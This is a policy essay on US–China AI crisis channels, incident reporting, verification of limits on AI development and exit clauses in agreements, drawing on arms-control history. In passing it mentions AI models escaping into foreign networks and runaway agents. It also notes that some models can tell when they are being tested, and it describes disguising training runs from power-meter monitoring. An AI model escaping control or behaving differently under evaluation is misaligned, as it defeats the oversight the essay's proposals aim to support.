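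American officials struggled to reach Chinese commanders after the EP-3 collision of 2001. Kurt Campbell, then a White House official, said in 2021 that the hotline had on a couple of occasions "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled maritime meetings and other military talks with the United States. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries restored the military talks only after Biden and Xi met that November.

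China had reasons for this. American ships and aircraft patrol near its coast far more often than Chinese ones patrol near America's. Chinese officers want those patrols to stop, and argue that rules would instead make them safer. Suspending talks also lets China show anger while giving up little. The Soviet navy had less reason to act this way because it followed American ships as closely as they followed it.

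One contact apparently did work. Ruhl mentions reports that in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack, General Mark Milley told his Chinese counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." The two men had known each other for about five years, which made the promise easier to believe than if it had come from a stranger.

AI accidents could affect the United States and China more evenly than naval patrols do. A model from either country could escape into the other's networks just as easily, and American officials already complain about attackers using Chinese models. Beijing therefore has a stronger interest in answering an AI hotline than a hotline about ships off its coast.

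### US–China talks on AI

American and Chinese diplomats and experts first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting had no significant results. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says the one-sentence statement took more than a year to negotiate.

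Under Trump, plans for new talks began with a narrower concern. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Treasury officials signalled that AI would come up in connection with "security and threats from nonstate actors", as Hass and Chan note in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* At the summit, the two countries agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). As of late July, they were still planning the talks.

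China and the United States held their "first dialogue" on AI during a round of trade consultations in the United States, China's commerce ministry said on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi was visiting Washington that week, and both governments then published accounts of what the presidents had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", and it puts the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November".

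Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said much more than the texts contain. In September he spoke of an emergency line and of risks such as runaway AI agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's report on the planned talks, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). On 10 November he said he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

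Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The public knows of this agreement through Bessent's remarks. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

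| Subject | In writing | Only in officials' remarks | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both September texts set it up | Officials would compare methods of testing models | Whether the November exchange took place |
| Incident channel | Both September texts promise one | It would carry warnings about serious incidents, such as runaway agents | Who staffs it and what follows an alert |
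| Nuclear weapons | The 2024 statement on human control | | How either side would check |
| Other military AI | | Humans must be involved in major operations | What counts as "major" |

By China's count, then, the dialogue has met once, in September, and the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was not a session. On 24 November the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next exchange as due that month, in a caption to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article on what the dialogue should discuss next. It is unclear whether officials met in the last six days of the month.

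### Who answers

A channel needs people who can understand an alert and act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel.

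So far the Treasury has led for the United States, and the commerce ministry has spoken for China. These officials know each other, which helps, but a trade dispute could close the AI channel too. Each country could instead name a permanent duty office with technical staff, and promise in writing to keep it open whatever happens to trade or military talks.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a coordinating group with military and civilian subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. The group would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set rules for notification and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the maritime consultations because those meetings have been regular and narrow in scope. But Beijing suspended those meetings in 2022, so a good format will not be enough to keep talks going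 if one side wants to show its anger.

American officials would also depend on companies for the facts. A 2025 California law gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. On that timetable, a Chinese ministry could find an escaped model long before American officials heard about it. Companies would need to report any escape into a foreign network within an hour or two, before they knew the cause.

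### What to report

In September it was "not clear what kind of incidents" would justify using the channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on the November agenda by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides must decide which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also says they should first agree on what counts as a serious loss of control.

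An opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily suggests that researchers use technical research channels to document cases in which a model violates safety expectations, for example by producing malicious code. This is sensible because such cases are common, and sending them all over an emergency line would make the serious ones easy to miss. The emergency line could be limited to a model that has left its developer's control and may have reached the other country, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a military system behaving in a way its commanders did not intend. Ruhl's example of the last is an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea.

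American officials should alert China before they have a full explanation. They could first report only what has happened, when it began and whether the AI system is still running, then give the probable cause a day later. If they waited until they were certain, China would often find the intrusion first, and their explanation would lose most of its value.

### How to share evidence

The country under attack needs enough information to find the intruder and check the developer's explanation. The developer could share the network addresses and accounts the model used, the times of its actions, and copies of any malicious files. It could do this without revealing the model's weights or how it was trained.

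Some safety information is riskier to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that a rival could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train that ability into its own models. Research into how models work internally has also occasionally led to more efficient designs. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) weighs whether a project would spread dangerous capabilities or expose sensitive information. It describes shared protocols as one of the safer areas for cooperation, and an incident form is a simple protocol.

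The hardest detail to share is the software flaw that let the model in. The victim needs to know about the flaw to fix it, but American systems may have the same one, and Chinese hackers could use it against them. The United States could send a fix with the warning, or withhold the details for a few days while American companies repair their own systems.

The developer's first message could also include a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the complete logs. The hash reveals nothing useful about the logs, but any later change to them would produce a different hash. When investigators saw the relevant parts, they could check that nobody had rewritten them since the alert. The developer could still have falsified them before sending the hash.

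### What each side refrains from

In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union banned specific actions that frightened the other side, and each gave up little by doing so. Ruhl notes that an American government commission on AI proposed a version for autonomous weapons, and that Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, has praised the agreement as a model. Here are some possible equivalents for AI.

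| At sea | In AI |
|---|---|
| Signals announce what a ship is about to do | Test agents carry an identifier that their developer can confirm |
| No mock attacks | No rehearsing attacks on the other country's live networks |
| Ships stay clear of the other side's formations | Agents stay out of nuclear command systems, hospitals and power grids |
| Officers review incidents every year | Engineers review them every three months |

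After an alert, the country whose model had escaped would shut it down where it could, keep the logs and not use any access the model had gained. The affected country could block the model and repair its own systems, but for 72 hours it would not retaliate or publicly accuse the other government. Either side could end the wait early if the attack continued or people were dying.

A state could abuse these rules by attacking on purpose and then reporting an escaped model. Requiring compensation for damage would make this more expensive, and engineers reviewing several "accidents" might notice that every one struck a target of military value. The victim should also keep the right to retaliate later, so the wait would protect an attacker for three days at most.

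Xiao suggests scenario exercises, which would let officials practise these decisions before they had to make them under pressure, and learn how the other side reasons and whom to call. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also argue for regular talks. But Chow reports that some former American officials favour the talks because they could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials think this is the main purpose, they will say as little as possible.

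### How much to sign

Many American sceptics of AI agreements can accept a hotline. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China: Talk, But Don't Sign Anything* supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American companies, but warns that discussions could drift towards enforceable limits on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also warns against treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation.

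Keeping incident rules separate from limits on AI development makes sense, since a dispute over limits could otherwise hold up a simple alert system. But refusing to sign any agreement would leave duty officers without instructions. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for captains' behavior without limiting the size of either fleet. An AI incident agreement could likewise designate duty offices and set reporting deadlines and the 72-hour wait without restricting which models anyone may build.

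Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could start with something smaller than a full agreement, such as publishing the names of the two duty offices and having them exchange a test message every day. If one office stopped replying, the other government would know before it needed to report an accident.

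## The practical means to slow down and to check that rivals have

The two duty offices could warn each other that a model had escaped, but neither could prove to the other that a company in its country had stopped training a more powerful one. In the summer of 2026, some of the people building the most capable models said publicly that nobody could prove this yet, and that someone should develop a way to do so before it was needed.

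### What the companies' staff asked for

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June essay about AI systems that develop their own successors, that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing work on the most capable models. This would give safety research and public institutions time to keep up. Anthropic could stop alone at once, but they expect this would mainly change which company was in front. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. If that were possible, they expect Anthropic would join, but they don't promise it. They also say that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but they don't propose answers.

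On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that governments would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Senior executives were among those who signed, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. About half of the early signatures came from Anthropic, where nearly one employee in ten signed, compared with about one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google.

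Clark later put the number of signatories at about 1,337 in his newsletter *Import AI 467*, including senior people from all the major Western companies. Their support does not show what Chinese developers would accept. The signatories also disagreed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design voluntary mechanisms before the government stepped in.

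### Objections to slowing down

One objection is that nobody has defined the speed limit. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, call "pacing" vague, and one sympathetic commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes admitted to having no idea how to measure the limit. Samuel Hammond, another commentator in the same post, suggests artificial "buffers" between jumps in what models can do, to give researchers and defenders time to adapt. A rule might, for example, require 90 days between jumps. But someone would have to decide what counts as a jump, and test scores may be misleading because some models can now tell when they are being tested.

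A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Fist and Khan expect these to include new cures and abundant robotic labour, and they consider slowing AI a drastic step. If it became necessary, they would restrict only the kinds of automated AI research that posed severe risks. Companies would move the staff and chips to other work, such as applying AI in medicine, making models safer or repairing vulnerable software. This would reduce the losses from a slowdown but make it harder to check. An inspector can tell fairly easily whether a data centre has been switched off, but would find it much harder to tell whether the AI agents running inside it are designing a drug or a better way to train AI. Fist and Khan also want the United States to extend its lead, which would give Beijing a reason to suspect the whole plan.

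Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, thinks the letter understates the danger. He doubts that security measures or oversight could contain AI that improves itself. If he is right, the tools would have to be able to stop development altogether.

These objections apply more strongly to slowing down than to preparing for it. A government that sees only a one-in-ten chance of needing a slowdown might still pay for the equipment now, because some of it will take years to develop. The main reason to hesitate is that officials could use equipment for monitoring computers to steal trade secrets or gather power for themselves, even if no slowdown ever happened.

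### What there is to limit

An agreement could restrict how developers train models, how they use new models internally, when they release them, or what research their AI systems do. The rules in the table are examples.

| What is limited | Possible rule | How to check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No training run above a set amount of computing | Chip records, power meters, visits, workload reports | Better algorithms achieve more with the same computing |
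| AI-run research | AI agents may not develop new training methods | Code reviews, resident auditors, screening of what the agents do | Many experiments need very few chips |
| Internal use | No use of a new model in the company's own research for 60 days | Usage records, staff interviews | Someone may run a copy on chips that nobody monitors |
| Release | No launch before outside tests | Customers and the press can see a launch | The company can go on using the model in private |

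Most proposals focus on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. One of the looser proposals, by Anthony Aguirre, also limits a computing cluster to 10²⁰ operations a second. This would prevent developers from rushing the largest permitted runs, since a cluster working at that rate would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations.

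A fixed limit on training compute restricts developers less as algorithms improve. If developers halved the compute needed for a given result each year, after three years a run within the limit could achieve as much as a run eight times the limit could have at the start. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by using more compute when they answer a question.

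This is why some researchers also want to limit the search for better algorithms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that could help. He cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

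Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually need more chips to test new methods. The largest clusters would probably be under inspection. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run there, they could look for methods that nobody had published or declared. A cheat could still develop and use a new method in secret, but not on the largest clusters.

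The need for human researchers also constrains hidden projects. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people may have the skills to advance the most capable models, and guesses that a legal ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a hidden project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. An agreement that let developers keep publishing weights would give every hidden project a good starting point.

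### What is ready and what is not

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how companies use thousands of chips over several months. Three use technology, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and spies. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rated how ready many verification methods were. They thought that governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews within a year, but that AI systems able to inspect secret data and report only a verdict were one to four years away.

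| Method | State of development | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Chip ownership records | Partly available from public sources | Smuggled chips, and how owners use the rest |
| Visits and resident inspectors | Usable once governments agree | Sites nobody has declared |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready within a year | Small, loyal teams |
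| Power meters outside the cluster | Prototype, tested on simulated data | AI-run research |
| Workload reports with spot checks | Research stage | Work that a company leaves out, unless inspectors can measure total use |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Need more development | Chips without such a device |
| Security features built into chips | Some in commercial use, none proven against a hostile state | Older chips, and secret flaws added by the maker |

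The methods that are ready now depend mostly on human judgement and luck. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, and copying an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. That programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. These incentives could work well against a project with hundreds of staff, but a lack of reports would give no assurance that a rival has stopped, because everyone who knows of continued work may be too loyal or too frightened to talk.

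### Finding the chips

Inspectors must locate AI chips before they can check how they are being used. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but has matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so governments could do much better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

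New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies are involved in making them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced processors, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of those processors, and three firms produce the specialised memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre. They would also need access to China's own chip factories, which Beijing is building up so that foreigners cannot cut off its supply.

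Existing chips are easier to find at large sites. Analysts can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, because these need large and unusual cooling equipment. A data centre a tenth of that size has cooling that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and one a hundredth of that size fits into a 12-metre container. In a test, one automated system for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

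This matters more for strict limits than for loose ones. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them could in theory reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. Real training runs are less efficient and take at least twice as long. Satellite searches may therefore be good enough to support the loosest limits but not the strictest, and they may become less adequate each year as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

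### Checking what the chips are doing

When developers train a large model, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Chips answering customers' questions have no such steady rhythm, so inspectors might be able to detect hidden training with a power meter on the incoming cable, without access to the computers.

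Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they followed it with a technique also used to track submarines and search for gravitational waves. They detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training from five minutes of data, using a meter that took at least two readings a second. One per cent of innocent samples set off a false alarm.

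They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. The best one hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs could still be detected from a full day of readings. In small trials, a developer using this disguise also needed between 93 and 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

Even a detector this good would flag some innocent companies. Suppose 1,000 large data centres had meters and one was cheating with the best disguise. At the detector's false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent over a day, inspectors could expect about one false alarm from the 999 honest sites and would have an 87 per cent chance of catching the cheat. A little under half of all alarms would be genuine, so an alarm would justify a visit but not a public accusation.

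The study used only simulated power data, and other machinery with a similar cycle could set off the alarm. The meter also would not show whether a site's AI systems were answering customers or doing AI research, since neither involves a large training run.

Inspectors would learn more from workload reports, in which a company would declare what its chips had done. They would repeat a random sample of the work on computers they trusted, and check that the declared work accounted for all the chip use recorded by meters. If a company reported enough work to occupy 85 per cent of its 10,000 chips, but the meters showed that 97 per cent had been busy, it would have to explain what the additional 1,200 chips had been doing.

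Devices that record the traffic between chips, or security features in the chips themselves, could provide still better evidence. But each side would worry that the supplier had hidden a flaw in them. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until engineers have developed and tested them much further.

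Even with perfect records of a model's training, inspectors could not tell how dangerous it was. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with inspections under a 1987 treaty that banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, so an agreement would have to limit things that inspectors can measure, such as computing power, even though these are imperfect guides to danger.

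### What inspectors would also learn

Few governments allow inspections, even though doing so could prove that they are complying with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that for any agreement to work, inspections must reveal enough to make cheating likely to fail, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a dangerous military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

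Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, a country gains 5 if it complies, 12 if it cheats undetected, and nothing if it cheats and is caught. It should comply only if the chance of being caught is above about 58 per cent. Satellites alone would give a 30 per cent chance, which is too low. Inspectors inside its data centres would raise the chance to 60 per cent, but they would also learn secrets worth 6 to the country, more than the 5 it gains by complying. It would therefore refuse the inspections even if it had no intention of cheating. If the inspectors could do the same job while learning secrets worth only 3, it would accept.

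Coe and Vaynman think Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War because he expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. Other governments took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and their doubts contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on arms without inspections. The most successful agreements of the period covered only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary spying.

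AI data centres are harder to check than warships but easier than weapons that can be readily hidden. Daley notes that they are large and use a lot of power, but that the same building may serve customers, spies and the armed forces. Inspectors checking one training run could also learn how quickly a country could bring more chips into use, where its shortages were and how a company organised its most valuable work. Even brief summaries might reveal how often the company ran experiments, especially if a rival kept the summaries and analysed them years later with better AI.

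The history of warship limits suggests starting with what inspectors can measure from outside, such as a data centre's power use. These measurements reveal some secrets, but far fewer than a visit would. The AI systems that Scher and Thiergart describe would help more, if both sides could agree on who builds them. Daley adds that the country under inspection should be able to check for itself what information inspectors have collected and kept.

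Even with better technology, rivals will have to decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that no scientist had calculated either number. They reflected how much doubt each government would accept. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise use every remaining doubt to demand stricter inspections, until the other side refused.

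Katzke and Futerman also doubt that states could control AI in general, because the technology has so many uses. They are more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence. Governments that expected racing to end in disaster would have less to gain by cheating and more reason to accept losing some secrets.

### Whether there is time to respond

Inspectors also have to catch cheating in time. Daley warns that discovering a forbidden training run prevents nothing if someone has already copied the finished model. Detection and response together must take less than the breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to gain a decisive advantage.

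| Case | Months to detect | Months to respond | Months to break out | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 4 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Research twice as fast | 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Twice as fast, quicker detection | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Twice as fast, quicker response | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

These figures are illustrative. In the first case, the other side has three months to spare. That margin disappears once AI makes research about 1.4 times as fast as it was at the start. If research becomes twice as fast, the cheating side gains its advantage two months before the response takes effect. An agreement that was safe when both sides signed it could therefore become unsafe within a year or two, even if neither side had cheated and the inspectors were as good as ever.

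The table assumes that research takes up the whole breakout time. If the cheat needed four of the ten months to move and install chips, faster research would not shorten those four months. Doubling the speed of research would then reduce the breakout time to seven months, and the margin would be zero instead of minus two months.

The time available also depends on how a country cheats. A government that expelled the inspectors would reveal its decision at once, but it could immediately use all the chips in its data centres. A hidden project might go unnoticed for many months, but it would have far fewer chips and would usually need longer. Planners should therefore calculate the time available in each case separately. An agreement could require some chips to be kept switched off or in storage, which would delay a government that broke it openly. The best protection against a hidden project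 is to account for as many chips as possible when the agreement begins.

Inspectors might detect cheating at a metered site within days, and AI could help them analyse the evidence. The response is harder to speed up because governments have to study the evidence, hear the accused side's explanation, consult their allies and decide what to do. Daley recommends agreeing beforehand on the procedure and the first penalties, such as closer inspections or the loss of some market access.

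He also wants technical experts from both sides to test the methods together before their governments adopt fixed positions. An international group of scientists did this for the ban on all nuclear tests, but it took two decades. For AI, he suggests short rounds of testing that could begin separately in each country. The United States and China could each put a power meter on one of their own data centres and have a team try to hide a training run from it. Such a trial would provide measurements from a large working site, which Kimpson and colleagues did not have, before either government had agreed to any limit.

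## Agreements that can be suspended, ended or restored

A successful trial of power meters would show that each government could catch the other cheating. Either might still refuse to sign a limit, because it could not know how valuable AI would be in three years or who would be ahead by then. An agreement to slow down gives rivals a way out of the race, but governments usually want the option to withdraw from the agreement, which would put them back in the race.

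### Why an easy exit both helps and hurts

Suppose a country gains 5 from an agreement if its rival complies, but loses 10 if the rival cheats and the country cannot leave for years. It should sign only if it puts the chance of compliance above about 67 per cent. If leaving quickly would limit the loss to 2, the threshold falls to about 29 per cent.

But the rival could leave just as easily. Suppose the rival has an 80 per cent chance of keeping to a firm agreement, but only a 50 per cent chance of keeping to one with an easy exit. The firm agreement is then worth 2 on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10), and the one with an easy exit is worth 1.5. The right to leave would make the agreement safer to sign but less useful.

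Governments often limit how long an agreement lasts. Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that governments unsure who will gain most from an agreement can sign for a fixed term and renegotiate when they know more. West Germany and Italy, for example, did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently without knowing what they would lose, so the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

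Many trade agreements have a different kind of flexibility, an escape clause, which lets a government under strong pressure at home suspend its obligations for a while and then resume them. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner concluded that using such a clause has to carry a penalty. Without one, governments would use the clause all the time, but if the penalty were too high, the clause would not help a government in trouble.

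The loss from leaving openly also has to be smaller than the expected loss from cheating. If a government that cheats has a 60 per cent chance of being caught and would then face a penalty of 8, its expected loss is 4.8. A government that wants to build a forbidden model would rather leave openly and lose 3 than cheat. If it would lose 6 by leaving, it would do better to stay in the agreement and train the model in secret.

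### Five arms agreements

Negotiators can include a withdrawal clause, which gives each party the right to leave, and a notice period, which delays its departure. An expiry date ends the agreement for everyone. An escalator clause lets the parties raise their limits if an outsider exceeds them. Snapback automatically restores suspended penalties or restrictions if a party breaks the terms.

| Agreement | Exit rule | How it ended | What the other side had given up |
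|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years' notice, taking effect at the end of 1936 at the earliest | Japan gave notice in December 1934 | Years of building battleships and Pacific bases |
| Nuclear testing moratorium, 1958 | None | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 | Its readiness to test in the atmosphere |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Six months' notice, with reasons | The United States left in June 2002 | Missile defences that Russia had little wish to build |
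| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Snapback of UN sanctions within 30 days | The United States left in 2018, and European governments restored the sanctions in 2025 | Most of Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges |
| New START, 2010 | Three months' notice, and a final expiry date | It expired in February 2026 | Larger nuclear forces, on both sides |

### How much warning the others get

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They signed no agreement and arranged no inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, though it would announce any tests beforehand. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, a series that must have taken a long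 time to prepare. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

When the Senate considered the 1963 test ban, American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. An AI company that paused training could similarly keep its engineers and chips together by using them for other work. It would then lose less if a rival abandoned the pause, but it could also leave more easily itself, and the rival would notice that.

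The Washington Naval Treaty required much longer notice. It limited the battleships of five countries and allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, a ratio that many Japanese officers resented. When Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, the limits remained in force for two years, and the treaty required the parties to confer within the first. Britain, France and the United States used that time to negotiate new limits among themselves. Japan had already begun designing the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, and laid its keel in November 1937. A notice period is the same length for every party, so it gives the most help to a country that made its plans before giving notice.

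The treaty had also barred the United States from strengthening its bases in Guam and the Philippines, which Japan captured in 1941 and 1942. The treaty only partly explains why the bases were weak, because Congress was free to strengthen them from 1937 but rejected a proposal to improve Guam's harbour in 1939.

The ABM Treaty's six-month notice period was long enough because defences against long-range missiles take years to build. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, saying that the United States needed protection from states such as North Korea. The United States began building missile silos in Alaska in June 2002, within days of the treaty's end, but did not install the first interceptor until 2004. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Still, Russia abandoned another arms treaty, START II, the day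 after the withdrawal took effect, and in 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences.

In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but it suspended the announcement one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it said it needed to give only one more day's notice, because the rest had already run in 1993. Many governments disputed this, but none could make it stay, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement should require any party that suspends its notice to give the full notice again before leaving.

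It should also account for faster AI research, which makes a fixed notice period less useful. Notice is still valuable if the limits and inspections stay in force until the notice period ends, because the other side then does not have to discover the breach for itself. In the earlier breakout example, that would save the other side four of the seven months it needed to detect and respond to a breach.

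### What happens when an agreement runs out

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments completed in 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. By then inspections had stopped because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments reached no agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

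The limits would lapse unless both presidents acted, so neither had to decide to end them. The Washington treaty, by contrast, would have continued after 1936 if nobody had given notice. An AI agreement that renewed every two years unless one side objected would give governments regular chances to reconsider without renegotiating all of it. A government that ended the agreement would also have to take the blame for doing so.

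Continuation by default cannot save an agreement that a government is determined to leave, as Japan showed. The default matters more when leaders are distracted, or when each side would accept another year but does not want to be the one to ask for it.

### Raising the limits or restoring the penalties

In London in 1936, Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches. Japan would not join them, so they added an escalator clause that would raise the limit to 16 inches if Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and its battleship *Yamato* carried guns of just over 18 inches. The United States fitted 16-inch guns to its new ships. Britain kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered, because changing the design would have delayed its ships.

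An AI agreement could include an escalator clause that lets the United States and China raise their ceiling on training runs by a fixed amount if a third country exceeds it. The inspections, the ban on dangerous uses and all other terms would stay in force. Without such a clause, one outsider might give both countries a reason to leave the agreement. The British experience suggests that a party should avoid commitments that only make sense under the original, lower ceiling.

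A snapback clause restores penalties on a member that breaks the terms. Under the 2015 deal with Iran, a participant that believed Iran was seriously violating its commitments could notify the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

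Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 and offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not satisfy the three governments, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay won only four of the Security Council's fifteen votes. The sanctions returned at the end of September.

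The procedure worked as intended, but it did not restore the deal. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. Iran said that an inspection arrangement it had made earlier that month no longer applied. The Europeans were also short of time, because their right to use snapback would have ended on 18 October, and an expiry date like this pressures the side making the threat to carry it out.

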